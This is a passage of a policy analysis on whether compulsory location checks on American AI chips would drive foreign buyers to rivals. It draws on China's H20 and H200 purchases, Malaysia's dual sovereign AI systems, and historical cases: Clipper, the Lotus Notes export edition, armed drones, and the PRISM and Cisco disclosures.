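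That collapse shows how much official pressure can do, but it is weak evidence of what the buyers themselves feared. American licences were also slow to arrive, and Chinese companies could hope for a better chip if they waited. Later restrictions look less and less like a response to location checks. In September 2025 the Chinese regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia product designed for China. In November Reuters reported that data centres with state funding would have to use Chinese AI chips. That rule also excluded AMD and Intel, whose chips had played no part in the backdoor dispute.

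Chinese policy on the H200 has been looser but erratic. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Beijing had approved purchases of several hundred thousand of the chips, mainly for three big internet companies. Few arrived. By July, officials were telling companies that they could buy limited numbers for training but should prioritize Chinese processors for inference. Total approvals could be below 200,000.

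The preference for Chinese chips in inference fits industrial policy well. Inference is the work Chinese chips already do best, so steering it to them gives domestic makers a market without holding back the training of new models. This evidence is not conclusive, because a regulator afraid of remote shutdown might also want Chinese chips behind services that millions of people use every day. But a regulator afraid of theft would hardly let developers keep training on Nvidia chips, which hold their most valuable models during that work.

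By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, two people told Reuters. Reuters attributed the delay to Beijing's concern about dependence on American technology. Several internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips. American conditions may also have added to the backlog. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which could not supply enough power to run them.

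The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $18 billion. But licensed H200 shipments brought in less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's $89 billion of data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July, which at that price means fewer than 30,000 chips. Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast for the following quarter. Most of the chips may have arrived after July, or Nvidia may not yet have counted them as sold. If neither is true, the estimate is too high.

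Several causes are at work in these numbers, and a location check has little to do with most of them.

| Cause of a lost sale in China | Example | Would dropping the location check restore the sale? |
|---|---|---|
| American export ban | Blackwell chips | No |
| Chinese import approval | H200s held in Hong Kong | Only if fear of access lay behind the refusal |
| State procurement rules | Chinese chips in state-funded data centres | Unlikely, since the rule covers all foreign makers |
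| Industrial policy | Chinese chips first for inference | No |
| A buyer's own fear of access | A bank or ministry that declines an approved chip | Yes |

Demand from private companies is the best evidence of buyers' own fears, and it has stayed strong. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules. At the list price of about $12,000 a card, the orders were worth more than $35 billion. The companies placed them even though their own government had accused Nvidia of hiding backdoors. Beijing could still stop the cards from being delivered, as it stopped the H200s.

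Smuggling supports the same conclusion. By the end of October a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. The increase is about 500,000 yuan, or $70,000, per chip. Servers with Blackwell chips were offered at more than 20 million yuan. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) warns that the H200 figure is an asking price, not proof of a sale. It also cites a university tender of 21 October that listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, far more than sellers were asking for a 950DT.

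Someone who pays that much either is not very worried about a hidden function in today's chips or plans to keep the chip off the internet. Either way, this demand is not evidence of how buyers would react to a compulsory location check, because the chips on sale do not yet have one. Such a check would also worry buyers of smuggled chips because it could reveal the smuggling, whereas lawful customers worry about what a government might learn.

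### What Malaysia chose

Malaysia offers a better test, because it can buy both American and Chinese chips and has no domestic rival to Nvidia to protect. In May 2025 a deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced a national AI system built on Huawei technology. The Malay Mail (2025) reported that the government planned to install 3,000 servers with Huawei's Ascend chips by 2026, which would have made Malaysia the first country to use the chips on a national scale. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, cited the news as proof of China's growing reach, and the government quickly withdrew the plan. It insisted that it remained "fiercely independent" in its choice of technology, according to Loo's *Unpacking Sovereign AI*.

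In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that Malaysia was again leaning towards Huawei, this time for an AI project worth 2 billion ringgit, or about $490 million (carried by Deccan Chronicle as *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning*, 2026). The project would use the 910C, one of the chips Washington had named in its warning. Telekom Malaysia, a state-linked company, would run the system and keep sensitive government information inside the country, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*.

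In late October, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim and asked him to include American companies in the project. The Thai business newspaper bangkokbiznews (2026) reported that the United States announced $50 million of support in November. On 9 December, Bloomberg reported that Malaysia was preparing two separate systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese (carried by Free Malaysia Today as *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China*, 2026).

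凤凰网's *马来西亚拟建两套主权AI系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, adds details about the negotiation. Rubio pointed out that Malaysia had let Huawei join its second 5G network after Ericsson had won the contract, and argued that American firms deserved the same treatment in AI. IBM would lead the American group, which would include Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business, and US chip restrictions would not delay the group's system. Malaysian officials disliked the request but intended to accept it.

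In the model's terms, Washington raised the American advantage by offering a subsidy worth about a tenth of the project, removing the uncertainty over licences and putting diplomatic pressure on the prime minister. Malaysia also had a great deal to lose outside the project. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), about 200 times the size of the government project.

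Much of that investment relies on American chips. Nvidia's partnership with the Malaysian conglomerate YTL alone is worth $4.3 billion, according to Domino Theory's *Malaysia's retraction of support for Huawei-powered sovereign AI project*. When Washington tightened its licensing rules in November, Malaysia's government asked for clarification and said it would notify 117 approved data-centre projects of the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026), but it did not tell them to look for Chinese chips.

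### The reasons buyers gave

Malaysia's stated reason for the project is control over national data, a concern close to a fear of monitoring. But that concern does not explain why Malaysia chose Huawei, whose chips would expose the country to Chinese law instead of American law. Keeping the servers in Malaysia under a Malaysian operator protects the data to some extent, whichever company makes the chips.

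Malaysia's interest in Huawei chips also has more ordinary explanations. Anwar's administration regarded the choice as purely commercial, according to a person familiar with its discussions cited in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of Bloomberg's September report. The communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, welcomed Huawei's promise to train 30,000 Malaysians in AI and develop 200 local partner companies, according to Xinhua's *China-Malaysia partnership keeps AI goals on track, says official* (2026). Fortune quotes a Malaysian advocate of working with both powers as saying that the approach gave the country "more room to negotiate".

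An article in Expat (2026) argues that Malaysia should always have at least two possible suppliers, so that it can turn to one if it loses access to the other. A country that follows this advice will buy some Chinese chips even if American ones are better, cheaper and free of location checks or any other monitoring.

The original plan put all government data, including classified material, on one platform. Officials now have to divide it between the two, and how they do so could reveal more about whom they trust. Keeping their most sensitive files off the American system would suggest that they fear American access more than Chinese access, whatever they say in public. If they split the data by ministry or cost instead, fear probably played a small part.

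The Gulf companies took American chips with security and reporting conditions attached, but they had few alternatives, and Washington later relaxed the terms for the UAE. In Egypt, Huawei is competing to build an AI data centre for the government, and American officials have been working on a rival offer. The US Department of Commerce has also set up an export programme to help American companies sell packages of AI chips, software and services in markets including Malaysia. Buyers in such contests are choosing between whole deals that include finance, training and diplomatic favours, so a location check would be one term among many.

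In these cases, only China's government openly gave tracking as a reason to avoid American chips, during the H20 affair. China also had the strongest other reasons to avoid them. Stated reasons are a weak guide to actual motives, because a ministry that wants a cheaper chip can cite privacy, and one that fears American surveillance may call its decision commercial to avoid offending Washington.

### What data would settle the question

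No country has yet had to choose between a chip with a compulsory location check and a good, available chip without one. Current evidence shows that demand for Nvidia chips survives accusations of backdoors and that some governments will consider Huawei chips despite American pressure not to, but not how many sales chipmakers would lose under a mandate. ITI's prediction could be right for ministries and wrong for cloud companies without making current sales figures look much different.

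Researchers could estimate how a mandate affects American sales by comparing regions with different requirements, which the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would allow Commerce to set. Comparing market share before and after a mandate would not be enough, because Huawei's chips will improve in the meantime. For example, American makers might win 80 per cent of tenders in two similar regions before Commerce requires ping checks in one and only site audits in the other. If their share then fell to 70 per cent in the region with pings and 76 per cent in the other, the 4-point fall in the second region would reflect Huawei's progress and other common causes. The extra 6 points in the first would be the best estimate of the share lost because of the pings. That estimate would be wrong if Huawei happened to send more chips to the first region, so researchers would also need Huawei's delivery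 times and prices.

They would also need many tenders. With 40 a year, a fall from 80 to 72 per cent is about three contracts, which could easily be chance. With 400 in each period, the same fall would be fairly convincing. Few governments buy AI chips that often, so the data would have to include private purchases, which companies rarely publish. Commerce could collect these data confidentially for the yearly assessment of foreign competition that the June text requires. It should also ask for the losing bids, because the gap between the winning price and the best alternative shows how large an advantage the buyer gave up.

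Nvidia could get some evidence much sooner by offering customers a small discount to switch on location reporting and counting how many accept. Customers can still refuse Fleet Intelligence, except for the neoclouds that must now use it. If nearly all of those with a choice accepted 1 per cent off a $30,000 chip, they would value avoiding monitoring at less than $300, and very few of them would leave for Huawei over a location check. If banks and ministries refused even a 20 per cent discount, chipmakers would have the evidence that their case against a mandate has so far lacked.

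## What happened when earlier exports carried government access

No chip maker has yet tried such an offer, but buyers have faced comparable choices. In the 1990s, American companies sold encryption products that gave the US government access to encrypted data. American armed drones come with conditions on how buyers may use them. In 2013, foreign customers learned that American agencies had been collecting data from online services they already used. The sales records are incomplete and each case had several causes, but these cases show what some buyers did when they could choose other suppliers.

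### The Clipper chip and key escrow

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed to encrypt telephone calls. The administration wanted callers to have strong protection against eavesdroppers, but it also wanted to still be able to tap phones under a court order. Its solution was key escrow, in which a trusted party keeps a copy of the encryption key.

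According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the factory gave each chip a unique secret key. Officials split a copy of that key into two parts, one for the Commerce Department and one for the Treasury. At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a temporary key to scramble the conversation. The chip then sent an extra block of data containing its serial number and the temporary key, which it had encrypted with its secret key.

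An investigator who tapped the line could read the chip's serial number, take it to both departments with a court order, and combine their two parts into the chip's secret key. That key decrypted the temporary key, which then decrypted the call. The parts for one phone were enough to hear both speakers.

The government had announced this access, but it classified the cipher, so most outside experts could not examine it. Buyers did not always know about the access, because AT&T's product literature for its Clipper phones did not feature the chip and customers had to know enough to ask. The National Research Council noted that escrow works like a secret back door for a user who has never heard of it. Private buyers were free to choose other products, but the council warned that a later administration could change that, and that widespread use of escrow would make it easier to ban other encryption.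 Critics of location checks now make a similar argument about kill switches.

AT&T was the only company to build a full product around Clipper. The device fitted between a telephone and its handset, and AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 units by early 1996. That total covers four models, and only two of them contained the chip. US government customers bought most of the Clipper-only units. The council thought foreign governments were highly unlikely to buy a phone that Washington had announced it could tap.

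Matt Blaze, who worked at AT&T at the time, recalls that the government had agreed to buy a significant quantity of the devices in return for the company's cooperation. He says in the caption to his photograph *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* that most of the government's units sat unopened in storage for over ten years.

Price, as well as distrust, contributed to these poor sales. The device cost more than $1,000. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) argues that the market would have rejected Clipper even if the government had solved the problem of trust, because Clipper required a special chip while software was making encryption almost free.

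### Foreign encryption products

Buyers who disliked American encryption had many foreign alternatives. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than DES, the ageing American standard. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that opposed the export controls, paid for part of the research, but a later count also found a large foreign supply.

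*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States. About 44 per cent of the foreign products were free. The foreign total was lower than in an earlier survey, but this does not show that supply had shrunk, because both surveys were incomplete and very few products appeared in both.

Neither team measured sales, so a little-used program counted as much as a popular one. The surveys show that foreign substitutes were easy to find, but not how many customers American companies lost. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* argues that Clipper damaged American companies' reputations and sales while European and Asian rivals advertised privacy, but it gives no sales figures.

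The surveys support only part of that account. Hoffman and colleagues found that foreign advertisements generally stressed American red tape and the weakness of the encryption that American companies could export. They also cite a presidential advisory committee, which reported in 1998 that foreign governments and local security companies often told customers that every American encryption product had a back door. In 2016, three years after the disclosures about NSA surveillance, Schneier and colleagues found that foreign makers' marketing rarely mentioned possible NSA back doors. ITI may still be right that Chinese chip makers would advertise "tracking-free" products, but encryption makers used that kind of selling point less than one might expect.

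After Clipper, the Clinton administration tried to give sellers a reason to build in government access. From the end of 1996, companies could export encryption of any strength after a single review if the product allowed the authorities to recover its keys. Products without key recovery faced tighter limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that the administration also hoped to influence what Americans bought, since most companies did not want to make separate versions for home and abroad.

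This arrangement, which resembles the proposal to give monitored AI chips faster licences, did not last. Companies said they were losing market share because of the controls, and they objected to a government role in key recovery. In January 2000 the Commerce Department published rules that simplified encryption exports, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). Mass-market products with strong encryption could then be exported without a special licence, whether or not they offered key recovery. Sellers had valued easier exports highly, but not enough to make key recovery a standard feature.

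Supporters of the Chip Security Act reject the comparison with Clipper. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that Clipper let the authorities read private communications, whereas a location check exposes no message content. It adds that a check could run on existing hardware. Both points are true of a ping check, so two of the main objections to Clipper do not apply to it.

Clipper is also a poor guide to how easily buyers could switch to rival AI chips. A programmer in Finland could write an encryption program and give it away, but making an AI chip requires an advanced factory and scarce memory. Clipper is more useful for understanding the fear that limited government access will grow.

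### The export edition of Lotus Notes

Lotus Notes was a popular American program for email and shared documents. US rules generally limited exported encryption to 40-bit keys, which an attacker with enough computing power could find by trying every possibility. Lotus, which IBM owned, wanted to give foreign customers 64-bit keys, and in January 1996 it announced a compromise with the government. IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996) quotes Ray Ozzie, the program's creator, as saying the company was "desperate enough to try to negotiate a short-term, pragmatic solution".

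The export edition of Lotus Notes chose a random 64-bit key for each message or document, according to a company document posted by Kaufman (1996) in *Re: Lotus Notes*. It encrypted 24 of those bits so that only the US government's private key could decrypt them, and attached the result to the data. The government then had to search for only the remaining 40 bits.

The difference in work is:

2⁶⁴ ÷ 2⁴⁰ = 2²⁴ ≈ 16.8 million

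A computer that tested a billion keys a second would take about 18 minutes to try every 40-bit key, but about 585 years to try every 64-bit key. The user could not simply delete the government's part, because the recipient's copy of Notes would check for it and would not decrypt a message without it.

The arrangement made foreign customers safer against everyone except the US government, against which they were no worse off than with the usual 40-bit export. That was a better deal than Clipper offered people who already had access to strong encryption. It resembles offering buyers a faster AI chip with monitoring instead of a weaker one without it.

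Lotus had announced the deal in a press release, but many customers missed it. In November 1997 the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that Notes had 400,000 to 500,000 users in Sweden, including the 349 members of parliament and 15,000 tax-agency employees (English translation forwarded by Metzger, 1997, in *RISKS 19.52*). The defence department's data security chief, Jan Karlsson, had not known about the American access. Gunnar Grenfors, the director of parliament's administration, objected that his colleagues handled sensitive information about Swedish interests and should not leave the keys with any foreign government.

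Swedish companies objected too. About 60 had firmly opposed depositing keys in the United States when a business federation surveyed them. The security chief of SKF, a bearing maker, worried about dishonest officials in American agencies. Lotus could not tell the newspaper which agencies had the government's key or what rules governed its use, which made it harder to answer such fears.

The encrypted part of each key travelled with the message, so the American government would have had to obtain a message before it could read it. The newspaper described this part as "deposited" with the government, which wrongly suggests a store of customers' keys in Washington. Charlie Kaufman, the Notes developer who had posted the document, complained in Kaufman (1999) that people kept rediscovering the old announcement and presenting it as a secret.

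The Swedish article named no customer that had abandoned Notes, and worldwide use of the program kept growing in the late 1990s. That is weak evidence that customers were content, because an organisation that kept its mail and internal documents in Notes could not replace it quickly. An American rival's export edition would also usually have had only 40-bit encryption. A customer could add foreign encryption software, but would then have to persuade all its correspondents to use the same product.

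The Swedish reaction suggests that buyers may not understand a feature even when its maker has disclosed it publicly. A ministry in Kuala Lumpur may buy AI servers through a reseller and never read Nvidia's announcement about location checks. If its officials first learn of the check from a newspaper, they may be angrier than if they had seen it in the contract, even though the check reveals far less than the access Lotus gave the NSA.

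### Armed drones and the cost of refusing a sale

Every buyer of American weapons knows the conditions of sale before signing. The buyer must usually get permission before passing the weapons to anyone else, and American officials may inspect them. For some sensitive equipment, embassy staff check individual items by serial number. A 2015 American policy also required buyers of armed drones to promise to follow international law and not to use the drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people. Unlike a location check, which only reports where a chip is, these controls restrict what the buyer does.

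For many countries the conditions hardly mattered, because the United States would not sell them an armed drone at all. The United States belongs to the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement whose members normally refuse to export drones that can carry 500 kg for at least 300 km, which included the American MQ-9 Reaper. China is not a member, and it sold armed drones, often for much less, to countries that Washington had refused or restricted, including Iraq, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan.

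The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted about 280 Chinese combat drones delivered to 17 countries in the decade to 2022. The United States delivered 12 in the same period, all to Britain and France. China filled a gap in the market, but these figures don't show that buyers chose its drones to avoid inspections, because many of those countries never had the option of an armed American drone with inspections.

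Some buyers regretted the substitute. Jordan put its six Chinese CH-4B drones up for sale in 2019, only a few years after buying them. The same year, a US inspector general reported that maintenance problems had left Iraq with only one fully working CH-4 out of more than ten. American officials had an interest in reporting the faults of Chinese weapons, but Jordan's decision to sell also suggests that the drones had problems.

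Customers disappointed with Chinese drones did not necessarily return to American ones. They could also buy Turkey's Bayraktar TB2, which became well known after its use in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. By CNAS's count, Turkey made about two-thirds of the world's armed-drone sales between 2018 and 2023, while China made about a quarter. In 2020 Washington loosened its interpretation of the missile agreement so that it could sell large, slow drones more easily, but by then other countries had established themselves as suppliers.

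The clearest dispute over American conditions was with the UAE, whose companies later accepted reporting duties to get AI chips. In January 2021 the UAE agreed to buy 50 F-35 fighter jets and 18 armed drones in a package worth about $23 billion. That December it ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France and, later in the month, suspended talks on the American deal. An Emirati official cited technical requirements, "sovereign operational restrictions" and the balance of costs and benefits. Washington had also pressed the UAE over its use of Huawei equipment.

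CSIS says Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have also reconsidered or retreated from F-35 purchases because of rising costs, a desire for autonomy and American control through the jet's software. The Pentagon's F-35 office denied in 2025 that the jet had a kill switch.

Buyers have more reason to resist conditions on weapons than a location check on chips. A government that fears losing control of its aircraft in a war has much more at stake than a cloud company that has to answer a ping, and it expects to keep the aircraft for decades. The drone trade is more informative about export bans. It supports Huang's warning that refusing sales helps Chinese suppliers, although Huawei still has too few chips to supply foreign buyers as freely as China supplied drones.

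### Forecasts after the 2013 disclosures

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists documents about American surveillance. One programme, PRISM, collected the contents of emails, chats and files from companies including Google, Microsoft and Apple under secret legal orders. The companies knew about the orders but could not discuss them with the affected customers, and nobody had offered those customers a choice about the access.

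Two months later Castro (2013), in *How Much Will PRISM Cost the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry?*, estimated that American cloud companies would lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion over three years. Castro worked for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. He assumed that American companies would have held 75 per cent of the foreign market in 2016 without the disclosures. His two scenarios lowered that share:

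| 2016 forecast | American share of foreign cloud market | Revenue from foreign market | Loss in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the disclosures | 75 per cent | $85.4 billion | None |
| Low estimate | 65 per cent | $74.0 billion | $11.4 billion |
| High estimate | 55 per cent | $62.6 billion | $22.8 billion |

Castro based the assumed falls largely on a survey of members of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Among respondents outside the United States, 10 per cent said they had cancelled a project with an American cloud company, and 56 per cent said they would be less likely to use one. He also cited a Swiss hosting company whose revenue had risen 45 per cent in a month. He acknowledged that the data were limited. Customers who are angry about a recent scandal may say they will leave, then find that leaving is expensive.

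Forrester's *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects* put the possible loss at up to $180 billion, or a quarter of IT service providers' revenue, if customers cared more about government spying than about the business benefits of the cloud. ITIF said in 2015 that losses would probably far exceed its original estimate of $35 billion, but it gave no new total (Fortune, 2015).

### What customers did afterwards

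Customers did not leave American cloud companies in the numbers that had been feared. Amazon's cloud revenue rose from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. In Europe, where some of the loudest complaints came from, local providers' share of the market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022, according to Synergy Research Group, which tracks the industry.

Still, American companies might have grown even faster without the disclosures, and some customers did leave. The German government said in 2014 that it would end a contract with the American telecoms company Verizon, citing concerns about surveillance. But losses as large as Castro's high estimate would be hard to reconcile with the falling share of European providers.

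Microsoft also came close to testing how much customers would pay to avoid American access. In 2015 it announced a German version of its cloud in which a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary would control access to customers' data. Microsoft could not reach the data without the subsidiary's permission, so an American order to Microsoft would have been much harder to carry out. The service cost more than Microsoft's ordinary cloud and lacked some of its features. In 2018 Microsoft stopped taking new customers for it, saying customers' needs had changed. Many Germans had objected to American surveillance, but apparently too few would accept the higher price and missing features to avoid it.

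American equipment makers had a harder time, especially in China. For the quarter that ended in October 2013, the network equipment maker Cisco reported that orders from China fell 18 per cent. Its executives acknowledged that the disclosures were making some Chinese customers hesitate. But orders also fell 18 per cent in both India and Mexico, and 25 per cent in Brazil, so a wider slowdown in emerging markets could explain much of the fall in China.

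Documents published in May 2014 described how NSA staff intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign customers and installed surveillance devices in it. A photograph showed workers opening a Cisco box. Cisco said it had not known about the interceptions, and its chief executive, John Chambers, complained to President Obama. The company later shipped some equipment to unrelated addresses so that the NSA could not easily tell who had ordered it.

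These revelations resembled Chinese fears about Nvidia's chips much more than PRISM did, because they involved hidden changes to hardware. Even so, Cisco's worldwide revenue fell only from $48.6 billion in the year to July 2013 to $47.1 billion the following year, then rose to $49.2 billion.

The damage in the Chinese state market was much clearer. Reuters reported in February 2015 that Cisco had 60 products on the central government's procurement list in 2012 and none by late 2014. About a third of foreign technology brands disappeared from the list over two years, while Chinese companies added thousands of products. Officials had a security reason to exclude Cisco, but they also had domestic companies to promote, including Huawei. The same two motives make China's later treatment of Nvidia's H20 difficult to interpret.

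### What separated rejection from toleration

How much information a government could obtain does not by itself explain these outcomes. PRISM gave the government access to the content of people's messages without their knowledge, yet most cloud customers stayed. Hardly any private customers bought Clipper, even though government access required a court order and the involvement of two separate agencies.

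| Product | Government access | What buyers knew | Alternatives | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper phones | Content of calls | Publicly announced | Many, often cheaper | Few private buyers |
| Lotus Notes export edition | Part of each key | Announced, but many users unaware | Few easy replacements | Protests, but no known large loss |
| Armed drones | Inspections and limits on use | Stated before the sale | Chinese, later Turkish | Rivals grew, mainly after US refusals |
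| Cloud services | Content, under secret orders | Nothing until 2013 | Weaker services | American companies kept growing |
| Network equipment | Implants in some shipments | Nothing until 2014 | Strong Chinese rivals | Chinese state buying fell |

The quality of the available substitutes fits the results better. Buyers could replace Clipper with a cheap program, but a European company that left Amazon would usually have had to accept a more limited service and pay to move its data. Chinese state buyers could buy network equipment from Huawei that was already good enough for most purposes. As in the Jakarta example, distrust probably matters most when the alternative is nearly as good.

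Buyers can act on their distrust of government access only once they know about it. Clipper's customers knew before they bought. Users of Notes and of American cloud services often found out after they had organised their work around the product, when leaving was expensive. Buyers of chips under a mandate would be closer to Clipper's customers, because the law and its rules would be public before the sale.

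Secret government access makes sellers' later assurances less believable. When Nvidia denied in 2025 that its chips had backdoors, Chinese customers already knew that the NSA had altered Cisco's products without Cisco's knowledge.

Only three of the cases come close to showing a free choice between a product with known American access or control and a realistic alternative. Private telephone customers rejected Clipper and the UAE withdrew from the F-35 talks, and both had a good substitute. Most European cloud customers stayed with American companies. Other buyers were less free to choose. American agencies bought Clipper phones because the government was trying to create a market for them, Chinese ministries stopped buying Cisco equipment after it was dropped from an official list, and many drone buyers never had an American offer to consider.

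The three cases suggest that officials should watch the quality of foreign chips more closely than the volume of complaints. They cannot establish a rule, especially since price and politics affected all three. Washington loosened its rules on both encryption and drones only after foreign products had spread. The yearly assessment of foreign AI chips in the June 2026 text could give the Commerce Department an earlier warning.
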